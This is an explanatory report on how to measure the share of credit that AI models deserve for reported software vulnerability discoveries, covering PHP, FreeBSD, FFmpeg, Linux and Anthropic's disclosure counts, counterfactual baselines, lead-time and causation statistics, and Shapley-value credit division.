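# Measuring how much AI contributed to reported vulnerability discoveries

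## How software vulnerabilities are found, with and without AI

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break its security, such as by reading private data or taking control of a machine. Specialists have searched for these flaws for decades by reading code and by running programs on strange inputs until something breaks. AI laboratories, security companies and software vendors now credit language models with many of the new finds, including some in code that experts had already reviewed repeatedly. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), a typical announcement, reports that its staff worked with an internal research model to find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Working with a model can mean that the model did nearly everything, or that people picked the code, built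 the tools and recognised the one good lead among many bad ones. Measuring the AI's contribution means separating the model's work from the people's, and then asking whether somebody would soon have found the same bug anyway.

Two flaws in PHP show how hard it can be to assign credit for a discovery. PHP is a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. On 21 October 2026, its developers repaired two critical flaws that had been in the code for more than a decade. *php2shell*, a write-up by the security company Calif, credits the discovery to Calif itself, OpenAI, and a second security company, Wiz. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that a Calif researcher came first, OpenAI's own researchers followed the same day, and Wiz found an additional flaw.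 OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* instead reports that Wiz independently found the same flaws as Calif. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces the discovery of one of the two flaws to an outside audit in 2024. PHP's developers could not agree on a repair, knew of no way to turn the flaw into an attack, and let the work stall. For that flaw, the AI-assisted researchers contributed a working attack in 2026, not the original discovery.

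Evaluators who judge whether a model is dangerous need to know how much of the skill is in the model itself, because that skill is available to everyone who can use the model. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find and report a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. The case would be much less alarming if the find had depended on an expert's tooling. A company shopping for a security product needs to know whether the product adds anything to a model that the company could rent directly. Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, have to plan for the volume of flaws being found. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that the developers of the PostgreSQL database postponed a release by three weeks to handle bug fixes, which were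 up 86% from the previous version. Governments from the United States to Japan told companies to patch PHP or consider taking their sites down, and they need to know how many more such emergencies to expect.

### From suspicion to CVE

A program might set aside memory for five numbers and then receive a request for the tenth. Languages such as C do not require a check that the request is within range. Without one, the program reads whatever is stored further along in memory, which might be a password, or overwrites it if the request is to write.

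*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real error of this kind that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied part of each incoming message into a 128-byte space, starting 32 bytes in, which left room for 96 bytes. The only length check allowed roughly 400. A stranger on the internet could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the space, overwrite the data that determines which instruction the processor runs next, and take over the machine.

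Such an error is a candidate finding until someone shows that it is real. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability once it has a reproducible test, the maintainer's confirmation or a fix. A member of PHP's security team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). An engineer who scanned other PHP projects for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds work on the language, produced reproducible tests and left each project's maintainers to decide whether they had a security issue, an ordinary bug or an invalid report (PHP Foundation, 2026, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*).

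A confirmed flaw then gets a fix and, usually, a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. The two PHP flaws received CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. One CVE can cover several bugs, and many bugs never get one. For example, ITPro reports that Microsoft researchers who scanned parts of the Linux kernel with an AI product filed 59 bug reports, which led to 33 CVEs.

The dates in this process matter as much as the labels. According to Calif's chronology, as relayed by OKDIARIO, its researcher found several routes of attack on 1 August. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a demonstration attack on 14 August, and PHP's team confirmed the next day that it worked. The fix took until 21 October. Tom's Hardware gives 11 August as the date of discovery, which in Calif's chronology is the date of the report. The ten-day discrepancy matters when working out who was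 first, or how much earlier the AI-assisted team found the flaw than a rival did.

### What the older methods can see

In a manual audit, a person reads the code with some idea of what it should do. An auditor can in principle catch any kind of flaw, including kinds that no tool has a rule for. Audits are limited by the auditor's attention. Carlini and colleagues suggest that reviewers skip files because they assume someone has already checked them, and they give the FreeBSD error as an example of a flaw that survived in such a file.

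Static analysis software examines code without running it. It looks for known bad patterns, or traces data from an outside input to a dangerous operation. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, illustrate the difficulty of writing such patterns with two flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Two of V8's compilers stored a count of inputs in a field that can't hold a number above 65,535, so larger counts lost their upper digits. The mistake is the same in both compilers, but the code around it looks quite different. A pattern loose enough to match both would also flag a lot of harmless code, while one strict enough to avoid false alarms would match only the compiler it was written for.

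Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable errors. The fuzzer feeds its inputs through a fuzz target, a small program that passes them to the code under test. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter those to make more inputs. Testers usually add a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which inspects memory accesses as the program runs and halts it at the first illegal one. Without a checker, a program that tries to read the tenth number in a list of five may keep running instead of crashing.

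A fuzzer finds a bug only if one of its inputs triggers it, and some triggers are very unlikely to turn up by chance. FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video, divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice yet. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a neighbouring part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues, who found this bug with Claude Mythos Preview, point out that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it for 16 years. That is good evidence that the existing fuzzing was not enough, but it doesn't show whether a fuzzer set up to vary the slice count would have found the bug quickly. An experiment can test that.

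Bug bounties are a way to pay for searches by any of the other methods. A vendor offers money for valid reports, and outsiders choose how to search, including with AI. Park and Yun's system earned $35,000 in bounties for four V8 flaws. A bounty record shows who reported a flaw and how much the vendor thought it was worth, but it may not show how the finder discovered it.

### An AI search in five stages

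Finding vulnerabilities with a language model still requires the work that auditors and fuzzing teams have always done. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools, files and checks (many sources call it a harness). The table splits the work into five stages and lists who or what may do each.

| Stage | Model | Scaffold or fuzzer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Ranks files, follows leads through the code | Orders the queue of files or past bugs | Picks the project, decides which attackers count |
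| Proposing a flaw | Reads code and describes how it could fail | Supplies past bugs as hints; a fuzzer skips this stage and just tries inputs | Suggests a type of flaw |
| Testing it | Writes an input meant to trigger the flaw | Runs the input; a fuzzer searches for one that works | Reproduces the failure by hand |
| Discarding false alarms | Re-examines the finding in a fresh session | Applies fixed rules, removes repeats | Judges whether an attacker could gain anything |
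| Reporting | Drafts the report | Attaches the test and its output | Decides what to send; the maintainer gives the verdict |

The first stage is the easiest to overlook because it is often finished before the model starts. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* describes a search of the WordPress source code that cost about $25. Before the search, the security firm Searchlight Cyber had chosen WordPress, adapted a prompt that OpenAI published for a mathematics problem, and set the goal of finding a chain of steps that would let someone without a login run commands on the server. The model did the rest, a substantial amount of work, in a little over ten hours. The $25 does not cover the human judgement that came before. According to Tom's Hardware, the PHP Foundation itself had asked for the audit in the Calif case. In Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview,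 people chose the project and the model ranked its files.

UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a report in TIME, says that the Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) to check whether a known WordPress weakness also worked against Drupal, another system for building websites. Eight hours later, the agent reported that the attempt on Drupal had failed and that it had found a problem in PHP. Nobody had asked it to examine PHP, but the task a person had given it involved PHP.

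At the proposing stage, help can come from much earlier work. Park and Yun's system, AFuzz, starts each search from an old V8 bug. One agent works out the root cause, and a second looks for other places in the code where the same cause could do damage. This is how AFuzz got from the old bug in one of the miscounting compilers to the new bug in the other. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, had found the old bug, so the new find drew on Big Sleep and a public bug tracker as well as the model that Park and Yun ran.

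Models and fuzzers mix most closely in testing. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a post on an Imperial College London research blog, describes a flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library, that neither finds alone. The library checks that an incoming file's colour format matches the one it expects. One wildcard value lets a file pass this check without the library comparing the number of colour channels, so a file can claim 13 channels where the library expects one. The mismatch has no visible effect until much later, when another function reads 13 values from a space meant for a four-byte pixel. A model reading the code accepts the check because it looks sound. A fuzzer working alone gets no signal when the mismatch arises and abandons the path long before the crash.

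CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, combines a model's code review with fuzzing. When the model classifies a piece of code as safe, it must write the assumption behind that classification into the program as a test (here, that the two channel counts are equal). A fuzzer then tries to make the test fail. If finding a bug requires both the model and the fuzzer, removing either one means missing the bug, so an assessor who credits each part with the bugs missed without it will count the same bug twice.

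In AFuzz, another agent re-runs each successful test to filter out false alarms, fixed rules warn about tests that work only with security features switched off, and a person decides what is worth reporting. In the PHP case, people did most of this checking. Tzadik at first took his agent's note for a mistake, and Wiz's specialists spent several more days understanding and reproducing the problem. Calif's researcher, Ryan Austin, had the same doubt. Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* reports his view that AI can find such holes but that it took a person like him to understand this one. Austin has an interest in crediting people, just as OpenAI has an interest in crediting its model, and neither statement is a measurement. Still, two experienced researchers nearly dismissed a correct finding, which suggests that a less careful user might have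 discarded it.

People outside the project that claims the discovery do some of the work at the reporting stage. Anthropic pays contractors to validate reports before it sends them. If a finder skips validation, the maintainers do it, often as volunteers, and estimates of the search's cost can easily omit their hours.

### Bugs that crash and bugs that do not

How much of this a machine can do alone depends heavily on the kind of bug. Memory errors suit automatic checking because they break a rule that is the same in every program, which is that it must not touch memory outside the space set aside. AddressSanitizer can enforce that rule regardless of what the program is for. A model can propose a hundred flaws, the scaffold can test them all, and the ones that trigger the checker are real errors. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, Claude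 Opus 4.6, all were genuine. However, the checker does not establish how much harm a bug could do. Anthropic's own researchers, for example, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into an attack.

A web page might show customers their invoices without checking who is asking, so that anyone who changes the number in the address sees somebody else's invoice. The program does not crash or access forbidden memory, and it returns a well-formed page, just as it does for the rightful owner. Programmers call this a logic bug, a gap between what the code does and what it ought to do. Recognising one requires knowing what the code ought to do, and in many applications nobody has written that down in a form that software can test. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found several ways past login screens, but they concede that their near-perfect method of confirming the model's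 reports does not work for bugs of this type.

The two kinds overlap. In V8, Park and Yun note, most vulnerabilities begin as logic bugs and corrupt memory only when someone exploits them. Their compiler miscount is an example. A test program with 66,000 inputs leaves the number 464 in the field, and the released version of V8 keeps running until a later step relies on the wrong count. Test builds of V8 have an extra check that stops the program at the miscount, which exposes the bug immediately. AFuzz also found a rounding function that gave wrong answers on two uncommon types of processor. That bug doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but it can be detected by checking the function's answers against JavaScript's written specification.

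An assessor should therefore sort reported bugs by kind before assigning credit. Confirming a memory error takes little effort, and a fuzzer is a serious alternative that might have found the same bug. For a missing permission check, the natural alternative is a human auditor, and confirming the bug probably involves considerable human work that the headline number leaves out.

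## Choosing what the AI's contribution is compared with

An assessor can only say how much an AI contributed by comparing the result with a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI or with a weaker one. For example, OpenAI ran a chain of AI agents against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in mid-October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents built working attacks on 948 separate flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. If nobody would otherwise have found any of these flaws, the AI contributed all 948. If an older model could have found 700 of them, the new one contributed 248. The number would change again if other people were about to report a third of them.

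Four baselines cover most of the decisions that people make with these numbers.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | The effect of the technology as a whole | How much a government should prepare for |
| The best AI already available | The effect of one new model | Whether to release it, restrict it or upgrade to it |
| The same model without its scaffold | The effect of the surrounding software | Whether to buy a security product or rent the model directly |
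| The same money spent on people or fuzzing | Value for money | How to divide a security budget |

### Problems with each baseline

Risk modellers often start from a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) then defines marginal risk as the risk added to that baseline when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. Nobody can observe a world without AI any more. Rival researchers use models too, so an assessor who takes "what everybody else found this year" as the no-AI baseline is comparing one AI with several others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, addresses this by suggesting 2021 as a reference year. It tracks a type of harm only if people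 could not cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. A fixed year keeps the baseline constant, but assessors can then only estimate what the searchers of 2021 would have found in code written in 2026.

A developer deciding on a release cares more about what is already on the market, because withholding a model protects few people if a rival's model finds the same flaws. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company adjust its safeguards after another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. (These are the rules of April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting them in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.)

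Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large change. If five successive models each find 30% more bugs than their predecessor, no single release looks alarming, yet the fifth finds 3.7 times as many as the model before the first. The comparison also depends on how a threshold is worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's cyber threshold, which requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticizes the developer for not saying how much uplift is material. If "tools" includes rivals' models, each new release from a rival also raises the threshold.

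A bare model can't open a file or run a test, so the practical baseline is a plain scaffold, perhaps access to the code, a command line and one general instruction. The assessor has to write down exactly what it includes. An ablation, which replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed, can then measure the difference the original scaffold makes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) warns that when engineers build a scaffold around one known class of bug, part of the capability moves from the model into the scaffold. A buyer who searches for other kinds of bug may then get much less from the system. To evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's framework instead calls for tests with the best scaffolds available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and treats even that result as a lower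 bound.

OpenAI compared the cost of its Linux run with the price of human work. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports the calculation. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for attacks of this kind, so 948 of them would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, compared with model fees of $1.2 million, or $1,279 per attack. The fees exclude the work of the security researchers who reviewed every attack and patch, but including it probably wouldn't overturn the result. Pesoli and colleagues use an illustrative range of half an hour to two hours to validate each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Even if each Linux attack took 20 hours to review at the top rate, that would add $5,000 and bring the cost to $6,279, still well below the smaller prize.

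The prizes are the weaker part of the comparison. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, what a buyer pays for a finding also reflects scarcity and exclusivity, so it isn't what the finding cost to produce. No contest would pay $20,000 apiece for 948 Linux attacks. At prize rates, $1.2 million would have bought between 17 and 60 attacks, but a fair comparison would estimate what hired researchers, or a fuzzing team and its computers, could have found for the same money, working on the same kernel to the same deadline. The costs on both sides should include the engineers' time to set up the search, which OpenAI's figure for model fees does not.

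### Capability and counterfactual contribution

A model's capability is what it can do, while its counterfactual contribution is how much people's discoveries, and their timing, differ from what they would have been under the baseline. The Linux run shows how much the two can differ.

OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days. Help Net Security reports that by then 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the main Linux code, 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299. Reuters' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives the number of previously unknown flaws as 588. That is the number left after subtracting the 61 and the 299 from 948. Subtracting the 43 as well would leave only 545, so the 43 were probably also counted in one of the other groups. If so, other people already knew about 360 of the flaws, or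 38%. OpenAI's patches may have sped up the repair of those 360, but OpenAI contributed almost nothing to discovering them.

Someone assessing danger should still count the 360. An attacker can use any flaw that is still open on the victim's machine, even one that other people would also have found, and repairs take time. PHP's developers took ten weeks to release a fix after Calif's first report. A model that can find the flaws that experts are finding in the Linux kernel could also search a hospital's billing software, where no experts are looking. Independent discovery by other people strengthens the evidence of capability, because it confirms that the flaw is real. But the assessor needs to check that the agents had no access to the public discussion. Pesoli and colleagues insist that reproducing a known bug isn't discovery, since whoever knows the affected component has already solved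 much of the search problem.

OpenAI's thresholds reflect this difference. Its framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The cyber thresholds include no such comparison. A model is rated "Critical" if, for example, it can work without human help to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. OpenAI applied that test to its Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and could not rule out the rating. It later gave the rating to GPT-6 Cyber, the model used in the Linux run, even though 360 of the flaws from that run were apparently not new.

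A modest capability can also make a large counterfactual contribution. The reporter who used free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin may have caught one that would otherwise have stayed there for years, because few people examine any given plugin. That would benefit the plugin's users, but it would be only weak evidence that the models are dangerous.

### How long the bug would have stayed unfound

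When an AI-assisted team finds a bug, two quantities describe what it changed. S(T) is the chance that, under the baseline, the bug would still be unfound at time T, counted from the day the team found it. The expected lead time is how much longer the bug would have stayed unfound on average, over all the ways that events might have gone without the AI. The two are linked, because adding up S(t) for every day from the discovery onwards gives the expected lead time in days:

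E[lead time] = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 onwards.

Suppose that, without the AI, a hypothetical bug has a 50% chance of being found after one month, a 30% chance of being found after a year and a 20% chance of being found after five years. S, the probability that nobody has found it yet, is then 50% at six months and 20% at two years. The expected lead time is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 60 = 16.1 months, of which 12 come from the 20% chance of a five-year wait. An assessor who reports only this average gives a misleading picture of the most likely outcome, in which the AI gained just one month.

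Average lead time also has no finite value if a bug might never be found under the baseline. The usual remedy is to cap the lead time, but the result depends heavily on the cap. With a two-year cap, the invented bug's expected lead time falls from 16.1 months to 8.9. S(T) needs no cap and suits questions tied to a date, such as how many open flaws a vendor would have shipped in next spring's release. Lead time is better for estimating how long users would have remained exposed.

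For a batch of bugs, the counterfactual contribution at time T is the sum of each bug's chance of still being unfound at T without the AI. If each of the 588 previously unknown Linux flaws had a 60% chance of staying unfound for a year, the run's contribution at one year would be about 353 flaws. The sum is still correct if the discoveries are not independent, for example because one new fuzz target would have exposed fifty of the bugs at once, but the actual number could then be much further from 353.

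"Unfound" also needs a definition. Pesoli and colleagues note that a bug left unpatched for twenty years wasn't necessarily unknown for all that time. Governments, brokers and private research groups have searched the same code for decades and don't publish everything they find. Defenders care about when the bug was first found by someone who would report it, while anyone estimating the risk of attack cares about when it was first found by someone who would exploit it, which may have been long before.

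Public events occasionally reveal what other researchers had privately found. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks for prizes. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. If the patch was the reason, several contestants had found the same flaw, and the AI's lead over the contest was two days. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, because entrants also withdraw for other reasons, and a Firefox update can break an attack without fixing the flaw it exploits. Two days would also be the lead over contestants who may have used AI themselves, and the lead over researchers working without AI could have been longer.

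### Necessary and sufficient causes

Epidemiologists and courts face a similar problem when a person exposed to a chemical falls ill. Some unexposed people fall ill too, so the chemical may not have been the cause. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) distinguishes two questions that people often confuse, the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". Whether a model helps teams find more bugs is a question about the effects of causes. Answering it well doesn't automatically settle whether the model was the reason that one team found one bug, which is a question about the causes of effects.

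*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses definitions that Pearl introduced in 1999. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a team which used the AI and found the bug would have missed it without the AI. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a team which worked without the AI and missed the bug would have found it with the AI.

Imagine 200 similar teams who search the same code for a month, half of them with a model, assigned at random. Of the 100 teams with the model, 60 find a particular bug. Of the 100 without it, 15 do. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so about 15 of the 60 successful teams would have succeeded anyway, provided that the model never makes a team miss a bug it would otherwise have found. PN is therefore 45 out of 60, or 75%. Of the 85 teams that failed without the model, 45 would have succeeded with it, which makes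 PS 53%. In general, if p is the success rate with the AI and q the rate without it:

PN = (p − q) / p = 1 − q/p

PS = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If "found" means "found by time T", PN is the same thing as S(T), provided that the baseline is the same.

The formulas assume that nothing else explains both the use of the AI and the discovery. This fails if staff use the AI on code they already suspect is full of bugs, because they would have found more there anyway. The formulas also assume that the AI never prevents a discovery, which it might do if an engineer spends the month checking false alarms instead of reading code. Tian and Pearl show that without this second assumption, the formula for PN gives only a minimum. In the example, the true value could then be anywhere between 75% and 100%.

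A success rate of double the baseline makes PN 50%, and some courts have used doubling as their standard of proof. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 case in which a US federal court required a plaintiff to show a doubled risk to prove that silicone implants had caused her breast cancer. By the same standard, "the AI probably made the difference" is a reasonable claim about a bug only if the AI at least doubled the chance of finding it. Hardly anyone announcing a discovery has measured that chance. Climate scientists have a similar difficulty because they have no second Earth to use as a control. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) reduces the problem, under certain assumptions, to estimating the chance of an event in the actual world and in a hypothetical one without the suspected cause. For most reported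 vulnerabilities, the chance of discovery without the AI will also have to be estimated.

Testing whether a method was necessary gives odd results when two methods would each have found the bug. Suppose a model finds a flaw on Monday and a fuzzer that was already running would have found it on Tuesday. If either is removed, the other still finds the flaw that week, so a test that removes one method at a time gives neither any credit. A manager who concludes that both are useless and cancels both will miss the flaw. Finding the Little CMS flaw takes a model and a fuzzer together, so the same test gives each full credit. Adding up these credits over a list of bugs can give a total well below or well above the number of bugs.

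### Dividing a total between the model and the scaffold

The same thing happens with counts. Suppose an evaluator runs two models in two scaffolds, on the same code and with the same budget, and gets these invented results:

| Confirmed vulnerabilities | Plain scaffold | Good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 10 |
| New model | 12 | 30 |

The new model adds 8 bugs with the plain scaffold and 20 with the good one. The good scaffold adds 6 bugs with the old model and 18 with the new one. The laboratory can truthfully claim 20 bugs and the scaffold's makers 18. These claims total 38, but the two improvements together added only 26.

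If the effects were additive, the best combination would find 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 bugs. It finds 30, and the extra 12 appear only when the new model and the good scaffold are used together. Anyone dividing the credit has to decide how to assign those 12.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each part's contribution over both upgrade orders. If the evaluator upgrades the model first, the model gets 8 and the scaffold gets 18. If the evaluator upgrades the scaffold first, the scaffold gets 6 and the model gets 20. The averages are 14 for the model and 12 for the scaffold, which add up to 26, or 30 with the base of 4. Each part is assigned what it adds alone plus half of the shared 12.

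*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains the general rule with employees who share a profit. For n parts, the credit of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the group, and v(S) is the number of bugs gained over the base when the evaluator upgrades only those parts. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two parts it is always one half. A third part, such as an expert's help, means eight combinations to test instead of four.

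*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists four properties and says that only this rule satisfies all of them. The credits add up to the total, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, parts that always contribute equally get equal credit, and credits calculated separately for two sets of results can be added together. The last property helps an assessor who has counted memory errors and logic bugs separately.

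Dividing the credit this way still requires a baseline. The 14 bugs credited to the model and the 12 credited to the scaffold measure progress from the old model and the plain scaffold. If the evaluator instead starts from no model, both cells in the top row become zero. The model's credit then rises to (12 + 30) / 2 = 21 and the scaffold's falls to (0 + 18) / 2 = 9, for the same 30 bugs. The division also treats every bug as equal and takes the four counts as exact, although a second run of the same system might find 7 bugs instead of 4.

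A more basic objection is that when parts interact, there may be no correct split to find. The Shapley value gives the model and the fuzzer half a bug each if either would have found it alone, and also if finding it took both. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) describes equal shares as intuitive in simple cases of interaction, and they may well be fair for dividing a bounty. But they don't show whether the team can safely drop one method, which is true only in the first case.

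*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly objects that when a formula multiplies several inputs together, each input gets the same credit, whatever its value. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all of its conditions, but the paper notes that dropping any one of them allows other divisions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes giving interacting parts joint credit. Its example is the formula X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with every input equal to 1. The Shapley value gives each input 1 of the total of 3, whereas the paper's method credits X₂ and X₃ as a pair. Another option is to give the interaction its own score, which in the bug example would mean 8 for the model, 6 for the scaffold and 12 for the interaction. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the usual conditions then allow more than one scoring rule, so the assessor has to choose.

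An evaluator who publishes all four counts lets readers avoid the argument, because most decisions need only one of the differences. A company that already owns the good scaffold should expect 20 more bugs from upgrading to the new model, while one with only the plain scaffold should expect 8 more. A company that already rents the new model should expect 18 more from switching to the good scaffold. The Shapley value of 14 matches none of these differences and is useful mainly for dividing a fixed sum, such as a bounty, between the people who built the model and the people who built the scaffold.

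## Checking what a reported count contains

OpenAI's total of 948 Linux flaws was a count of working attacks, all of which researchers had reviewed. Other headline totals are counts of suspected flaws that nobody has checked, and news stories call both "vulnerabilities". Before assigning credit for any part of a total, an assessor should find out what was counted, in which software and on what date, and then trace the findings to the resulting fixes and CVEs.

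Anthropic's figures are a good example because the company publishes a count for most of these stages. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update from 22 May, gives headline counts of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity for the partners and 23,019 of all severities for the open-source search. It also cites Mozilla's 271 in Firefox 150. The partner and open-source counts cover different software and different severities, so they can't be compared directly.

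### From candidate finding to CVE

The 23,019 findings are candidates. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before triage.

The next group is the findings that a person has checked. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, judge whether each bug is real and how severe it is, and write the reports. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the firm judges it real, even if someone had already reported the same bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

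Anthropic then reports findings to maintainers and calls them "disclosed", which, as Coopersmith pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), means that the maintainers know about them but the public may not. Next, Anthropic counts the reports that maintainers "acknowledged", which only means that they replied. Ideally it would count the reports they accepted as valid. It then counts patches and public identifiers, which are either CVEs or GitHub Security Advisories (GHSAs), notices that projects publish on GitHub.

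The table shows the open-source total on two dates. The November numbers come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). For May, the counts of reports, patches and identifiers are the dashboard's, as quoted by Coopersmith. The confirmed findings for May come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), and the remaining May numbers come from Anthropic's update.

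| Unit | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers | 88 patched findings had one | 733 identifiers, 230 of them CVEs |

A row can include findings that are not in the row above. Most of the reported findings skipped the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything at once, so the 5,087 may include false alarms. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after a firm's review, so more than 4,000 confirmed findings had not. The 85% obtained by dividing 5,087 by 6,009 is therefore not a meaningful rate.

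The unit also changes in the last row. In May, Anthropic counted patched findings that had an identifier. In November, it counted identifiers, including those for unpatched findings. One finding can have several identifiers. For example, three flaws in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, have four CVEs and three GHSAs between them. The rise from 88 to 733 therefore overstates the increase in bugs with an identifier.

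Totals can also fall. Anthropic's November count of reported findings was lower than its October count because many reports turned out to duplicate earlier Anthropic reports. An assessor should therefore save a dated copy of any live dashboard.

A success rate depends heavily on what its denominator counts. Anthropic's patches come to 12% of its reports, but only 1.7% of its candidates. The security firm Trail of Bits runs a similar project, and its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs that the firm had reported, of which 466 (23%) had fixes in the projects' code. Even the 12% and 23% rates, which both use reports as the denominator, are not directly comparable, because Trail of Bits also submits fixes, which probably speeds up the repairs.

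Severity ratings also change during review. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 (62%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. The headline count was 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, of which Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 to be confirmed as real and that severe.

### Why so few findings have become CVEs

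*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, compares the more than 23,000 candidates with 126 published CVEs. That is one CVE for every 183 candidates, or about 0.5%. This does not mean that the other 99.5% were errors.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Reviewers have checked 200 of them and found 180 to be real. Of those 180, 30 repeat known bugs, and maintainers have so far fixed 60 of the other 150. They group 40 of the fixes under 20 CVEs and release the other 20 without a CVE. The number of CVEs is then 2% of the number of candidates, although only 10% of the reviewed candidates were wrong.

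In Anthropic's case, delay accounts for most of the gap. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and Anthropic had sent 3,225 straight to maintainers. That left at least 28,000 candidates, about three quarters of the total, that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. The backlog is also growing. Since May, Anthropic had added about 15,000 candidates but only about 3,500 reports. CVEs can be late too. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July described backlogs in publishing them.

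Waiting for review doesn't explain all the reports without a known patch. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would have no known patch five months later. The share is approximate because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Some maintainers are short of time, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Others may have decided that a bug was harmless, or fixed it without telling anyone.

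Merging lowers the last number too, as do the real bugs that maintainers repair without publishing an advisory.

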